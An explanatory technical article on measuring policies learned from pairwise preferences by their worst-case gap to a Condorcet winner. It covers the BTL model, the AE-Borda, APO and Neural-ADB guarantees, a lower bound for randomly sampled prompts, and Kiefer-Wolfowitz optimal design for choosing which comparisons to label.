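# Worst-case suboptimality against a Condorcet winner as a measure of policies learned from pairwise preferences

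## The measure and the ideas behind it

Worst-case suboptimality against a Condorcet winner measures how well a policy has learned from pairwise preferences. A policy here is a rule that picks one response for every prompt. The Condorcet winner for a prompt is the response that beats or ties every other in head-to-head comparison. The measure is the largest amount by which the policy's pick falls short of the winner on any prompt, so a policy scores well only if it does tolerably well on all of them.

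The measure belongs to the study of contextual dueling bandits, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns from comparisons between options instead of numerical scores. Its main application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's choices between answers. Those choices cost money, especially where only an expert can make them, so researchers have designed algorithms that decide which comparisons to pay for. Three of these algorithms come with a theorem that bounds the worst-case shortfall. They are AE-Borda, introduced in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023); APO, in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024); and Neural-ADB, in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual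 Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

### Preference data and the reward behind them

The running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL's answer was Jacob Zuma, a former president. GPT-4's answer was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The human judge preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the judge's preference make up one data point.

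In bandit terms, the prompt is a context, x, and each possible response is an arm, a. The theory of the worst-case gap assumes that a policy π picks a single arm, π(x), in each context, although a deployed language model samples its responses from a distribution. The label budget T is the number of comparisons the developer collects. Das and colleagues note that most practical RLHF draws prompts uniformly at random from a pool. Under active sampling, the learner chooses which prompts and which pairs of responses to send to the labellers.

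Labellers disagree with each other and with themselves, so the theory needs a model of noisy verdicts. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. It supposes that every response to a prompt has a latent reward r(x, a), a score that nobody observes, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b in context x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

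Here σ is the logistic function, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful Ramaphosa answer has reward 2.0, the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa" has 1.9, and "Jacob Zuma" has 0. Then the careful answer beats "Jacob Zuma" in 88% of comparisons and the bare name in only 52.5%.

Adding the same constant to all three rewards would leave these percentages unchanged, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that pairwise data can identify reward differences but no absolute level. A difference of 2.0 still corresponds to an 88% win rate on every prompt. A developer would need only a few dozen verdicts to show that Zuma is the worse answer. Distinguishing a 52.5% win rate from a coin toss would take about 1,600 verdicts on that one pair, and even then the effect would be only twice its standard error.

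No developer can buy 1,600 labels for every pair of answers to every prompt, so labels on one prompt have to carry information about others. The simplest way to arrange this is to use a linear reward. A language model already turns each prompt and response into a feature vector, a long list of numbers. Liu and colleagues give its length as 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. If the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, the outcome of a duel depends on the weights and on the feature difference z, the vector of one response minus that of the other for the same prompt. A label on any prompt is then evidence about the same weights. This approach depends on realizability, the assumption that the true reward lies in the class of functions being fitted.

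The logistic function σ flattens as the difference in reward grows. When one answer is far better than another, nearly everyone picks it, so the votes give little information about how much better it is. The curvature constant κ measures this loss of information. It is the largest value of 1/σ′ over all possible reward differences, where σ′ is the slope of σ. At a difference of zero, 1/σ′ equals 4, at 2 it is about 9.5, and at 10 it is about 22,000. Guarantees for learning from preferences typically weaken as κ grows, and κ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

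### The Condorcet winner

The Condorcet winner is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied majority voting. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) defines it as an arm that beats every other arm with probability at least one half. *ANACONDA* (2022), an earlier paper on dueling bandits whose preferences shift over time, requires strictly more than one half. The definitions differ only when two arms tie. The weaker one is more convenient for language models, because two answers may be equally good and neither should count as a mistake.

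Under the BTL model, a Condorcet winner always exists and is the response with the highest reward. A prompt has finitely many possible responses if their length is capped, so at least one of them, a, has the highest reward. For any other response b, the difference r(x, a) − r(x, b) is at least zero. Since σ is increasing and σ(0) = 1/2, a beats b with probability at least 1/2, so a is a Condorcet winner. If b has a lower reward than a, then a beats b with probability greater than 1/2, so b is not a Condorcet winner.

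This argument holds for any increasing σ that equals one half at zero, so Mehta and colleagues can state their problem for a general link function, the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. Even the reward is unnecessary. According to *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026), it is enough that preferences are transitive, meaning that if i wins at least half its duels with j, and j at least half its duels with k, then i wins at least half its duels with k. The arms can then be ordered, and the top one is a Condorcet winner. Without transitivity, majorities can form a cycle that leaves no winner, as in the three-response example of *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

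### The worst-case gap

Once the Condorcet winner and the highest-reward arm coincide, one can express a policy's shortfall against the winner as a difference in reward. The worst-case gap of a policy π is

max over x of [ max over a of r(x, a) − r(x, π(x)) ].

The inner part is the gap on a single prompt. It is zero when the policy picks a Condorcet winner and positive otherwise. In the running example, a policy that answers with the bare name has a gap of 0.1, and one that answers "Jacob Zuma" has a gap of 2.0. The outer maximum is the largest gap over all prompts.

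This formula appears, in slightly different notation, in the papers on AE-Borda, APO and Neural-ADB. AE-Borda reaches it indirectly, through each arm's chance of beating a randomly drawn arm; the arm with the highest chance is the Borda winner. Under the BTL model, the gap on a prompt is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller would prefer the best response to the policy's own. If the worst-case gap is 0.1, no alternative beats the policy's answer more than 52.5% of the time on any prompt. The gap doesn't measure how serious an error is, so a wrong drug dose and a clumsy haiku can have the same gap if labellers reject them equally often.

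### Average gap and cumulative regret

Most work on learning policies uses a less strict criterion, the average gap. In *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026) take the same shortfall on each prompt but average it over p, the distribution of prompts after deployment. They and others also call this expected simple regret. RLHF already optimises something close to it. The standard objective in the survey by Liu and colleagues is expected reward over a distribution of prompts, with a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Without the penalty, maximising expected reward is the same as minimising the average gap.

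The worst-case gap and the average gap both measure losses to future users, the people who will rely on the finished policy. Cumulative regret measures losses to the people the system serves while the learner is still collecting data. It adds up the shortfalls of the arms shown over T rounds. Each duel shows two arms, so a round's shortfall can be counted in two ways. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes an average version, which takes the mean shortfall of the pair, and a weak version, which takes only the smaller one. If the learner shows a user the bare name and "Jacob Zuma", with shortfalls of 0.1 and 2.0, the round adds 1.05 to the average version and 0.1 to the weak one.

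Which loss matters depends on who is harmed by bad choices during the experiment. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast two trials. In a trial for a severe disease, every wrong treatment harms a sick person, so cumulative regret is the right loss to minimize. A cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream before selling any of them cares only about the one it finally sells. Buying preference labels for a language model is usually more like the cosmetics trial, because a paid annotator who reads a bad answer loses very little. Showing two answers to live users and asking which they like falls somewhere between the two trials.

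### One hundred prompts

One policy can have a smaller average gap than another but a larger worst-case gap. Suppose there are 100 equally likely prompts, including the question about the South African president. Policy A has a gap of 0.01 on each of the other 99 prompts but answers "Jacob Zuma" to this one. Policy B has a gap of 0.1 on every prompt.

| | Gap on 99 prompts | Gap on the president question | Average gap | Worst-case gap |
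|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.0299 | 2.0 |
| Policy B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Policy A's average gap is (99 × 0.01 + 2.0)/100 = 0.0299, less than a third of Policy B's, but its worst-case gap is twenty times Policy B's. Averaged over the hundred prompts, the best available response would beat A's answer in 50.6% of votes and B's in 52.5%. On the president question, it would beat A's answer in 88% of votes.

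B is preferable because nobody may know how often the president question will come up. If it makes up more than about 4.5% of the traffic, as it might in the week of a South African election, B is better on average too. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so a policy's worst-case gap bounds its average gap under every distribution of prompts, and a developer can use this bound without forecasting which prompts users will send. No smaller number bounds the average gap under every distribution, since users might all send the one prompt on which the policy is worst. Mehta and colleagues call the measure "stronger" than expected suboptimality for this reason.

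An average gap gives far weaker information about single prompts. If the average is ε, the gap on a prompt with probability p(x) can be as large as ε/p(x). For Policy A that limit is 2.99, which is at least roughly the right size. For a prompt that one user in a million sends, the limit is 30,000 when the average gap is 0.03, so it doesn't exclude any possible gap.

Some experimental evidence for the value of uniform guarantees comes from control problems with numerical rewards. In *Near-optimal Policy Identification in Active Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mehta and colleagues (2022) sought policies that do well in any state, and built AE-LSVI, an algorithm that queries a simulator at the states where the best action is most uncertain. They compared it with LSVI-UCB, which keeps regret low from a given set of starting states. On one task, controlling plasma in a fusion device, LSVI-UCB had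 an average return of 17.8 from the usual starting states, against 15.2 for AE-LSVI. From shifted starting states, LSVI-UCB dropped to 10.1 and AE-LSVI to 14.3. On a second plasma task, AE-LSVI's advantage after the shift was small, 14.0 against 13.3, and another standard method matched it. A single shift is also a much milder test than a search for the worst state. Still, the results fit the theory's prediction that the uniform method has a somewhat lower return from the usual starting states but loses less from others.

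Because the measure takes a maximum, one rare prompt can determine a policy's grade. Suppose the president question turns up once in 10,000 prompts instead of once in 100. Policy A's average gap falls to about 0.0102 and hardly anyone sees its mistake, but its worst-case gap is still 2.0 and it still ranks below B. Brunskill and colleagues object to criteria of this kind for that reason. They consider it very strict to require near-optimal choices in every context, and point out that a policy that works very well on average is often enough.

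They also show that attention to rare contexts can use up labels. In one of their constructions, with the number of contexts set at 50, a single context makes up 98% of the traffic and the other 49 share the rest. A sampling plan that minimises the largest uncertainty anywhere spreads its labels evenly and gives the common context only 2% of them. For the same number of labels, the resulting bound on the average gap is more than three and a half times as loose as the bound from a plan that takes the traffic into account. (The labels in this construction are numerical rewards, but the difficulty does not depend on that.)

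The objection is convincing when a developer knows what prompts to expect and can tolerate an occasional bad failure. It is less convincing for a public chatbot, whose users keep sending prompts that nobody foresaw. Even then, the maximum is taken only over a defined set of prompts, so a guarantee for a pool of training prompts does not automatically extend to prompts outside it.

### Why low cumulative regret is not enough

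An algorithm with low cumulative regret can still have a large worst-case gap, so the many such algorithms in the bandit literature can't be assumed to do well on this measure. The simplest counterexample, from Brunskill and colleagues, arises when the learner may choose its own contexts. Given 100 prompts, it can select the same one in every round, find a good answer to it, and show that answer from then on. Its cumulative regret stays low, but it may have learned nothing about the other 99 prompts.

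The problem remains even when the learner doesn't choose the prompts. If prompts arrive at random over 10,000 rounds and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the president question, the learner can expect to meet that question about once, and a gap of 2.0 adds about 2.0 to the total regret. A good algorithm might accumulate regret of the order of √10,000 = 100 over the same period, so the failure barely changes the total. A standard method converts a bound on cumulative regret into a guarantee for a final policy, but, as Li and colleagues observe, the guarantee holds only for the distribution of starting states used in training.

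With a single context, the two quantities are more closely linked, but minimising one still conflicts with minimising the other. If a learner finally recommends each arm with probability equal to the share of rounds in which it tried that arm, its expected shortfall is exactly its expected cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds, so low regret does imply a decent recommendation. However, Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the regret an algorithm guarantees during exploration, the larger its worst-case final shortfall must be. An algorithm with the best possible regret tries inferior arms only about ln n times in n rounds, so it takes longer to identify the best arm reliably. Its final shortfall can shrink no faster than a power of n, whereas sampling all arms evenly makes the shortfall shrink exponentially. This holds for large n, but for small or moderate n the regret-minimising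 algorithms sometimes recommend better arms.

The two traditions also use confusingly similar terms. Verma and colleagues write that Neural-ADB's worst-case gap "decreases at a sub-linear rate", meaning that it falls roughly like 1/√T, so four times as many labels halve the bound. But "sub-linear regret" describes a cumulative sum that grows more slowly than T.

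## AE-Borda: a guarantee for the worst prompt by way of the Borda score

AE-Borda is the oldest of the three algorithms. Mehta, Neopane and colleagues presented the first version, then called Borda-AE, at a workshop in July 2023 (*Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*). It reduces comparisons between two arms to a score for each arm, which is how often that arm would beat one drawn at random. Because the score is a single number, methods built for numerical rewards apply to it, and one of those methods already had a guarantee for every context.

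### Where the measure came from

In the setting that AE-Borda addresses, the learner picks the contexts during training, and only its performance afterwards counts. Mehta and colleagues took this setting from Char, Chung and colleagues, in *Offline Contextual Bayesian Optimization*, a 2019 paper whose main application is nuclear fusion. A simulator lets engineers set the state of a plasma and try out a control on it. Each state is a context, and the goal is a policy h that makes the following sum large:

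Σ over x of ω(x) · f(x, h(x)).

Here f is a numerical reward, and the weight ω(x) reflects how likely or important the context is. This is an average criterion, as Mehta and colleagues say.

Char and colleagues' theorem bounds the policy's total shortfall as a fraction of the most that any policy could lose over all contexts. They conclude that no context will have especially bad results. That is true in the limit, because a sum of non-negative terms goes to zero only if every term with a positive weight does. For a finite budget it is a weak assurance, because one context can have a large shortfall even when the average is small.

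The maximum over contexts comes from Li and colleagues, whose three joint first authors include Mehta. They required the policy to be within ε of the best action in every context, and proved that their sampling rule achieves this with high probability after a number of queries that grows roughly as 1/ε². They also tested the rule on four benchmark problems from Char and colleagues, plotting the largest shortfall in any context. The rule was often among the best methods, but did poorly on the problem with the most contexts (sixteen). None of the more sophisticated methods beat a simple one there that visited the contexts in turn. AE-Borda applies the same criterion and nearly the same sampling rule to duels.

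### The Borda winner and the Condorcet winner

Mehta and colleagues took the Borda score, an arm's average chance of beating a random opponent in the same context, from Xu, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits*, who studied a learner that can either measure the value of an option or duel two options. In the example of the South African president, the careful answer has a Borda score of 0.70, the bare name 0.67 and "Jacob Zuma" 0.12. (These figures leave out duels of an answer with itself, which would not change the order.)

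Under the BTL model, the Borda scores always rank the arms in the same order as their rewards. An arm with a higher reward has a better chance of beating every possible opponent, so its average chance of winning is also higher. The Borda winner is therefore the arm with the highest reward, which is also the Condorcet winner.

Without a reward model, the two winners can differ. Suppose that labellers choose among three arms with these probabilities:

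| | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm a | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Arm b | 0.49 | – | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Arm c | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | 0.25 |

Arm a narrowly beats both of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. Arm b loses narrowly to a but beats c 99% of the time, so it is the Borda winner by a wide margin. No set of rewards could produce this table under the BTL model, because a is slightly better than b and would therefore have to beat c slightly more than 99% of the time. The preferences are still transitive, which guarantees a Condorcet winner but does not make it the Borda winner.

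Das and colleagues write that "the Condorcet winner is also the Borda winner but the converse is not true". The table is a counterexample to the first half. The second half is also false under the BTL model, which they assume, because there a Borda winner is also a Condorcet winner (ties aside). They use the claim to argue that AE-Borda is compared with a weaker opponent than APO, their own algorithm, is. But Verma and colleagues write that both papers use the same performance measure, and the formulas in the two papers are indeed the same.

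A later version of the APO paper may explain the disagreement. In it, Das and colleagues describe the Borda winner as an action with a higher reward, on average, than another randomly chosen action. Taken literally, this description fits any arm with above-average reward, including the bare name in the running example. Such an arm would be a weaker benchmark, but AE-Borda's theorem does not use it.

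### How AE-Borda chooses its comparisons

AE-Borda starts with a few comparisons chosen at random. After that, each round has four steps.

1. Estimate the Borda score of every arm in every context from the labels so far, with an upper and a lower confidence bound.
2. For each context, take the highest upper bound of any arm (the optimistic value) and the highest lower bound of any arm (the pessimistic value). Pick the context where these two values differ most.
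3. In that context, pick the arm with the highest upper bound as the first arm, and draw the second arm uniformly at random.
4. Show the pair to a labeller and record which arm won.

The random second arm makes the first step easy. If a win for the first arm is coded as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected value of this label is exactly the first arm's Borda score, and the random choice of opponent only adds noise. The learner can then fit the scores by kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts the value at a new point from the values at similar points, where a function called the kernel measures similarity. The method also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and the confidence bounds are the prediction plus or minus a multiple of that uncertainty.

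The second step ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice of arm. Suppose the score of the careful answer lies between 0.65 and 0.75, and that of "Jacob Zuma" between 0.05 and 0.45. The second interval is four times as wide, but more labels on "Jacob Zuma" would narrow it without changing the policy. The prompt's optimistic and pessimistic values are 0.75 and 0.65, a difference of only 0.10. If another prompt has two answers whose scores both lie between 0.45 and 0.70, its difference is 0.25, so AE-Borda selects that prompt next.

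When the budget runs out, AE-Borda returns a pessimistic policy. In every context, this policy picks the arm with the highest lower bound from any round, so it does not pick an arm whose estimate is high but poorly supported.

### The theorem

With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case gap of the returned policy is at most of the order

(L/√T) · (B + Φ_T · √log(1/δ)).

B limits how irregular the reward function and the Borda function can be, and L converts differences in Borda score into differences in reward. Φ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that T noisy observations could reveal about the unknown function. It is small if the function is simple enough to estimate well from a few observations. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula, because the kernel lets labels on one prompt inform the estimates for others.

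Mehta and colleagues prove the theorem with a short chain of inequalities that relies mainly on how AE-Borda chooses prompts. If all the confidence bounds hold, the policy's shortfall in Borda score on any prompt is at most the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic values there in any given round. In each round, AE-Borda queries the prompt where this difference is largest, so the difference on the queried prompt bounds the difference on every other prompt. That largest difference is at most the width of the confidence interval for the arm AE-Borda plays. Each label narrows the intervals around it, so the average width over T rounds shrinks like Φ_T/√T. Multiplying by L turns the bound on the shortfall in Borda score into a bound on the shortfall in reward.

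The rate depends on the kernel. A linear kernel with d features has an information gain of order d log T, so the worst-case gap shrinks like d log T/√T. For linear rewards under the BTL model, Das and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an expected gap of smaller order than d/√T, however it picks its comparisons. AE-Borda's rate with a linear kernel therefore has the best possible dependence on d and T, up to the logarithm. The squared-exponential kernel can represent much more complicated functions, but its information gain is of order (log T)^(d+1). With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, the exponent would be 769, and the bound would be useless for any realistic number of comparisons.

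Comparisons with random opponents would add substantially to the learner's loss if its performance during learning counted. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, study how to find the arm with the highest Borda score while keeping cumulative regret low. They prove that this regret must grow at least as fast as d^(2/3)T^(2/3), an average loss per round of order T^(−1/3). AE-Borda's final gap shrinks faster, roughly as T^(−1/2). The two results are compatible because duels against poor arms add to cumulative regret but not to the final gap.

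### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that the reward function and the Borda function both belong to the class of functions that the kernel can represent, and that their norms, which measure how irregular they are, have a known upper bound B. Such theorems usually assume this only for the reward. Mehta and colleagues admit that the extra requirement is "not ideal" and checked it numerically on 1,000 random reward functions for each of several settings. The Borda function had a smaller norm than the reward in 89% of cases with one-dimensional contexts and actions, and almost always in higher dimensions, but in only 16% of cases with no context. These results suggest that the Borda function is usually no more irregular than the reward, but they don't show that the two belong to the same class.

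Das and colleagues object that when the reward is linear in the features, the Borda score generally isn't. Suppose a prompt has three responses, each described by a single feature equal to its reward, with values 0, 1 and 5. Their Borda scores are 0.14, 0.37 and 0.99, but a straight line through the first two would give the third response a winning probability of 1.32. The Borda score is an average of logistic curves, so it flattens towards 0 and 1 while the reward does not.

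Das and colleagues point out one exception. If every prompt-response pair has its own feature, any function is linear in the features. But then d equals the number of prompts times the number of responses, and a label on one prompt gives no information about any other. The objection is serious for the linear rate, which depends on an assumption that the BTL model itself usually violates. It doesn't affect the general theorem, and a more flexible kernel may be able to represent both functions, though the information gain would be larger.

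The second assumption is that an arm's shortfall in reward is never more than a constant L times its shortfall in Borda score. The smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences guarantees this for a value of L equal to the curvature constant κ. Mehta and colleagues say that it is enough for the Lipschitz constant of σ, its steepest slope, to be at least 1/L, but this is not enough. The steepest slope of the logistic function is 1/4, so L = 4 would always meet their condition. Yet two Borda scores never differ by more than 1, so L = 4 fails as soon as one response has a reward more than 4 below the best. With L equal to κ, AE-Borda's bound grows in proportion to κ, as Das and colleagues say, whereas APO's grows only with √κ.

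### The cost of random opponents

Random opponents make L large in practice, especially for language models. Suppose random strings of text have reward 0 and two sensible answers have rewards of 10.0 and 9.9. About 1,600 direct comparisons would show which answer is better. But both answers almost always beat random strings, and their win rates against them differ by about five in a million. If nearly all opponents are random strings, L has to be about 21,000, close to the value of κ for a reward difference of 10.

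Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They call the Borda function "a blunt tool" and the situation for language models "especially grim", because uniformly chosen sequences are likely to be gibberish. Das and colleagues make the same criticism, and their algorithm chooses both arms. AE-Borda-DPO, a later variant of AE-Borda for language models, takes the opponents from a fine-tuned model instead.

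### The synthetic test

Mehta and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten random reward functions with one-dimensional contexts and actions, and simulated the labels with the BTL model. Each run started with 25 random comparisons and ended at 500. One baseline chose both contexts and actions at random. The other picked the first action by its upper confidence bound, as AE-Borda does, and differed from AE-Borda only in choosing contexts at random. AE-Borda had the lowest regret of the three at both the median and the worst context.

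The result supports the claim that choosing contexts helps, but the test conditions suited the method. The reward functions were smooth, and random opponents in a one-dimensional action space are far more informative than gibberish. No baseline compared two promising actions with each other. The test had no rare contexts, so the improvement at the median does little to address Brunskill and colleagues' objection that guarding against rare contexts takes labels from common ones.

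A real application would also depend more heavily on the kernel. Char and colleagues found that an algorithm that picks its own contexts can do more harm than good if the model misjudges which contexts are difficult. AE-Borda runs the same risk because it chooses where to collect labels entirely from its own estimates of uncertainty.

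## Random and designed choice of prompts on one worked example

AE-Borda chooses which prompts to label, whereas most developers draw theirs at random from a pool. Das and colleagues constructed an example in which a learner that draws prompts at random will very probably have a large worst-case gap, whichever responses it compares. The example has only two features and two responses per prompt, so a reader can check every step by hand. The statistical theory of optimal design provides a simple remedy.

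### One prompt in ten thousand

Each of N prompts has two responses, a and a′. The reward is linear, so a is better than a′ by the product z·θ*, where z is the feature difference (a minus a′) and θ* is the true parameter. The example sets

- z = (1, 0) on N − 1 ordinary prompts,
- z = (−1/2, √3/2) on one odd prompt,
- θ* = α(1/2, √3/2), with α = 2 log(N − 1).

The product is α/2 on an ordinary prompt and α(−1/4 + 3/4) = α/2 on the odd prompt, so response a is better on every prompt by the same amount, log(N − 1).

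Suppose the first feature measures how detailed an answer is and the second how accurate it is. On ordinary prompts, a is more detailed than a′ and equally accurate. The odd prompt is the question about the South African president, where a is just the name "Cyril Ramaphosa" and a′ is a long paragraph about Jacob Zuma. Labellers like detail, but they give accuracy 1.7 times as much weight, so they prefer a.

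Now let N = 10,000 and T = 500. The reward difference is log 9,999, or about 9.21, so a labeller prefers a in 9,999 comparisons out of 10,000. The learner draws 500 prompts at random and gets one label on each. It misses the odd prompt with probability 0.9999^500, which is about 0.951. If it does, all 500 labels favour a with probability 0.951 again. Both things happen with probability 0.905. (Das and colleagues use the simpler lower bound 1 − 2T/N, which is 0.9 here.)

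The learner then fits the parameter by maximum likelihood over all vectors of length at most α = 18.42, the length of θ*. Every label came from a prompt with z = (1, 0), so only the first component affects the likelihood, and a larger value always fits better. The estimate therefore has all the allowed length in that component and equals (α, 0).

This estimate gives the right answer on all 9,999 ordinary prompts. On the odd prompt it gives a reward difference of −α/2 = −9.21, so the policy picks a′, with a predicted 99.99% of labellers agreeing. In the illustration, the training data contain evidence that people like detail but none about accuracy. The worst-case gap is 9.21, while the average gap is 9.21/10,000, or about 0.0009. A test on 500 fresh random prompts would miss the error 95% of the time.

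A better fitting method would not solve the problem. If the true parameter were α(1/2, −√3/2), labels on ordinary prompts would look the same, but a′ would be the better response on the odd prompt. A learner that has never seen a label on the odd prompt can't distinguish the two cases.

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) uses the same worst-case measure and gives a similar example. The learner must take prompts as they arrive and gets one label on each. The two responses differ only in a feature that has no effect on reward, except on the last prompt, where they differ only in the feature that matters and the better response has a reward higher by 2. The learner therefore gets only one relevant label, which is wrong 12% of the time. Hence no algorithm can bring the expected worst-case gap to zero in this setting, however many labels it collects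 on the earlier prompts.

### What the lower bound depends on

Das and colleagues prove that random sampling of prompts leaves the learned policy with a constant gap when the pool is much larger than the label budget, so the pool size N has to grow with the budget T. Their abstract states the result without this condition. If N stays at 10,000 and the budget grows, the probability of missing the odd prompt falls to 37% at 10,000 labels, 5% at 30,000 and less than 0.01% at 100,000. Labellers in this example almost never disagree, so one label on the odd prompt is nearly always enough to correct the policy.

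Das and colleagues say that the problem becomes trivial once T exceeds N, because the learner can label every prompt. This holds for a learner that goes through the pool in order, but one that samples at random with replacement still has a 37% chance of missing the odd prompt when T equals N. When labellers disagree, a single label per prompt is also weak evidence of which response most of them prefer.

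With noisier labels, random sampling recovers the 1/√T rate, but with a much larger constant. The odd prompt receives about T/N of the labels, so the error there shrinks like √N/√T. A learner that needs 250 labels on the odd prompt must collect about 2.5 million in all.

Other work has found the same kind of penalty. In *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025), the bound for passively collected data contains a coefficient for how badly the data cover the comparisons that matter, but the bound for actively chosen data does not. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that if all n comparisons come from a model that rarely generates some of the responses to a prompt, the error is at least of order √(C/n), where C measures how poorly the model covers the target. It also shows that retraining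 the model between batches removes most of this penalty, because the better model generates more informative responses. Retraining would not help with the odd prompt, since the prompts would still arrive at random.

The gap is as large as 9.21 partly because Das and colleagues let the reward difference grow with N. They did this so that the labels would almost certainly be unanimous, which forces the fit to a single answer. This also raises the curvature constant κ to about N², or 100 million, and a guarantee that grows with κ is of little use when κ is that large.

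The same failure occurs with less extreme rewards. Suppose the reward difference is 2 on every prompt, so that a wins 88% of comparisons, and the learner adds a slight penalty on the length of its estimate, as most software does. If the sample misses the one odd prompt, the penalty keeps the second component of the estimate at zero, and the learner again picks a′ on that prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, the worst-case gap is 2 with a probability of about 95%.

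The failure does require a direction in feature space that almost no prompt covers. If 100 of the 10,000 prompts had the odd feature difference, 500 random draws would miss all of them only 0.7% of the time. Nobody has shown that real prompt pools resemble the example, and some evidence suggests they don't. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection had little or no benefit over random selection for online direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The study tested only one selection strategy, on two datasets, and measured nothing like a worst case over prompts, but it is a reason not to treat the lower bound as a forecast.

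### Optimal design

A learner that can choose its prompts has to decide how to divide its labels among them. Statisticians call such a division a design. Formally, a design π assigns to each available comparison, with feature difference z, the share π(z) of the labels that it receives. The design determines a d × d matrix,

V(π) = Σ π(z) z zᵀ,

which records how much information the labels provide in each direction of feature space.

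Suppose for the moment that each label were a direct measurement of a reward difference, with noise of variance s². After T labels, the estimated reward difference for a comparison z would have variance

(s²/T) · zᵀ V(π)⁻¹ z.

The last part, zᵀ V(π)⁻¹ z, is the variance factor of that comparison. It depends on the features and the design but not on the labels, so a developer can compute it before paying for them.

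The variance factor matters for the worst-case gap because a policy picks the worse of two responses only when its estimated reward difference has the wrong sign. The estimate must then be off by at least the true difference, so the shortfall on a prompt can't exceed the estimation error for that comparison. A design that keeps the largest variance factor small therefore keeps the shortfall small on every prompt. The design that minimises the largest variance factor is called G-optimal.

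A design can also aim to estimate the whole parameter vector precisely. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V(π), which minimises the volume of the confidence region around the estimate. This criterion does not explicitly involve the worst comparison, and it is usually easier to optimise.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that the two criteria select the same designs, and that the largest variance factor under such a design is exactly d, the number of features. The largest factor can't be lower than d under any design, because the average of the variance factors, weighted by the design's own shares, is always d. Shifting a little of a design's weight to a comparison z changes the logarithm of the determinant at a rate equal to the variance factor of z minus d. No such shift can raise the determinant of a D-optimal design, so no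 comparison has a variance factor above d under that design.

This result does not depend on the number of prompts. A pool of ten thousand prompts and a pool of ten million have the same best possible variance factor if their features have the same dimension.

### Half the labels on one prompt

The example has two features, so by the theorem, some design has a largest variance factor of 2. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that an optimal design on exactly d distinct points weights them equally. The example has only two distinct feature differences, so the odd prompt gets half of the labels and the 9,999 ordinary prompts share the other half.

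With two independent directions, the variance factor for each direction is one over its share of the labels. The standard errors below assume s = 1 and T = 500.

| | Random sampling | Optimal design |
|---|---|---|
| Expected labels on the odd prompt | 0.05 | 250 |
| Variance factor, ordinary prompts | 1.0001 | 2 |
| Variance factor, odd prompt | 10,000 | 2 |
| Standard error, ordinary prompts | 0.045 | 0.063 |
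| Standard error, odd prompt | 4.5 | 0.063 |

A vote gives less information than a direct measurement. For two nearly equal responses, 1/σ′ is 4, which acts like a noise variance of 4 and doubles every standard error in the table. On the odd prompt, the standard error becomes 8.9 for random sampling and 0.13 for the design. The figure for random sampling is calculated as if the odd prompt had a twentieth of a label. In a typical run it has no label, and the error there is bounded only by the limit the learner imposes on its estimates.

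No pool with one comparison per prompt can give random sampling a variance factor above N, so this example is the worst case for random sampling. The design has a smaller drawback. It raises the standard error on ordinary prompts by about 40%, because half of the labels go to the odd prompt. A developer who cared only about the average squared error over the pool would give the odd prompt about 1% of the labels.

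The linear approximation breaks down at the reward difference of 9.21 that Das and colleagues chose. At that difference, 1/σ′ is about 10,000, so even 250 labels on the odd prompt would leave a standard error of 6.3 on the size of the difference. Choosing the better response is still easy, because practically all 250 labels favour a. If all 500 labels favour a, the constrained maximum-likelihood fit recovers θ* exactly, because the direction of θ* lies midway between the two feature differences, which now have equal weight.

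Two labels would be enough, one on an ordinary prompt and one on the odd prompt. Both favour a with probability 0.9998, in which case the fit is the same. APO always queries the comparison it is most uncertain about, so it reaches the odd prompt by its second query.

### Designs for preference data

Scheid and colleagues apply this theory to RLHF almost unchanged. Their algorithm, ODPO, starts from a pool of prompts with several generated responses each and lists the feature difference for each pair of responses to the same prompt. It then computes a near-optimal design with the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step, it finds the comparison with the largest variance factor and shifts some of the labels to it. Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed that the largest factor equals d at the optimum, so the algorithm can stop when that factor is close enough to d. It would solve the worked example in one step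 if it started from equal shares.

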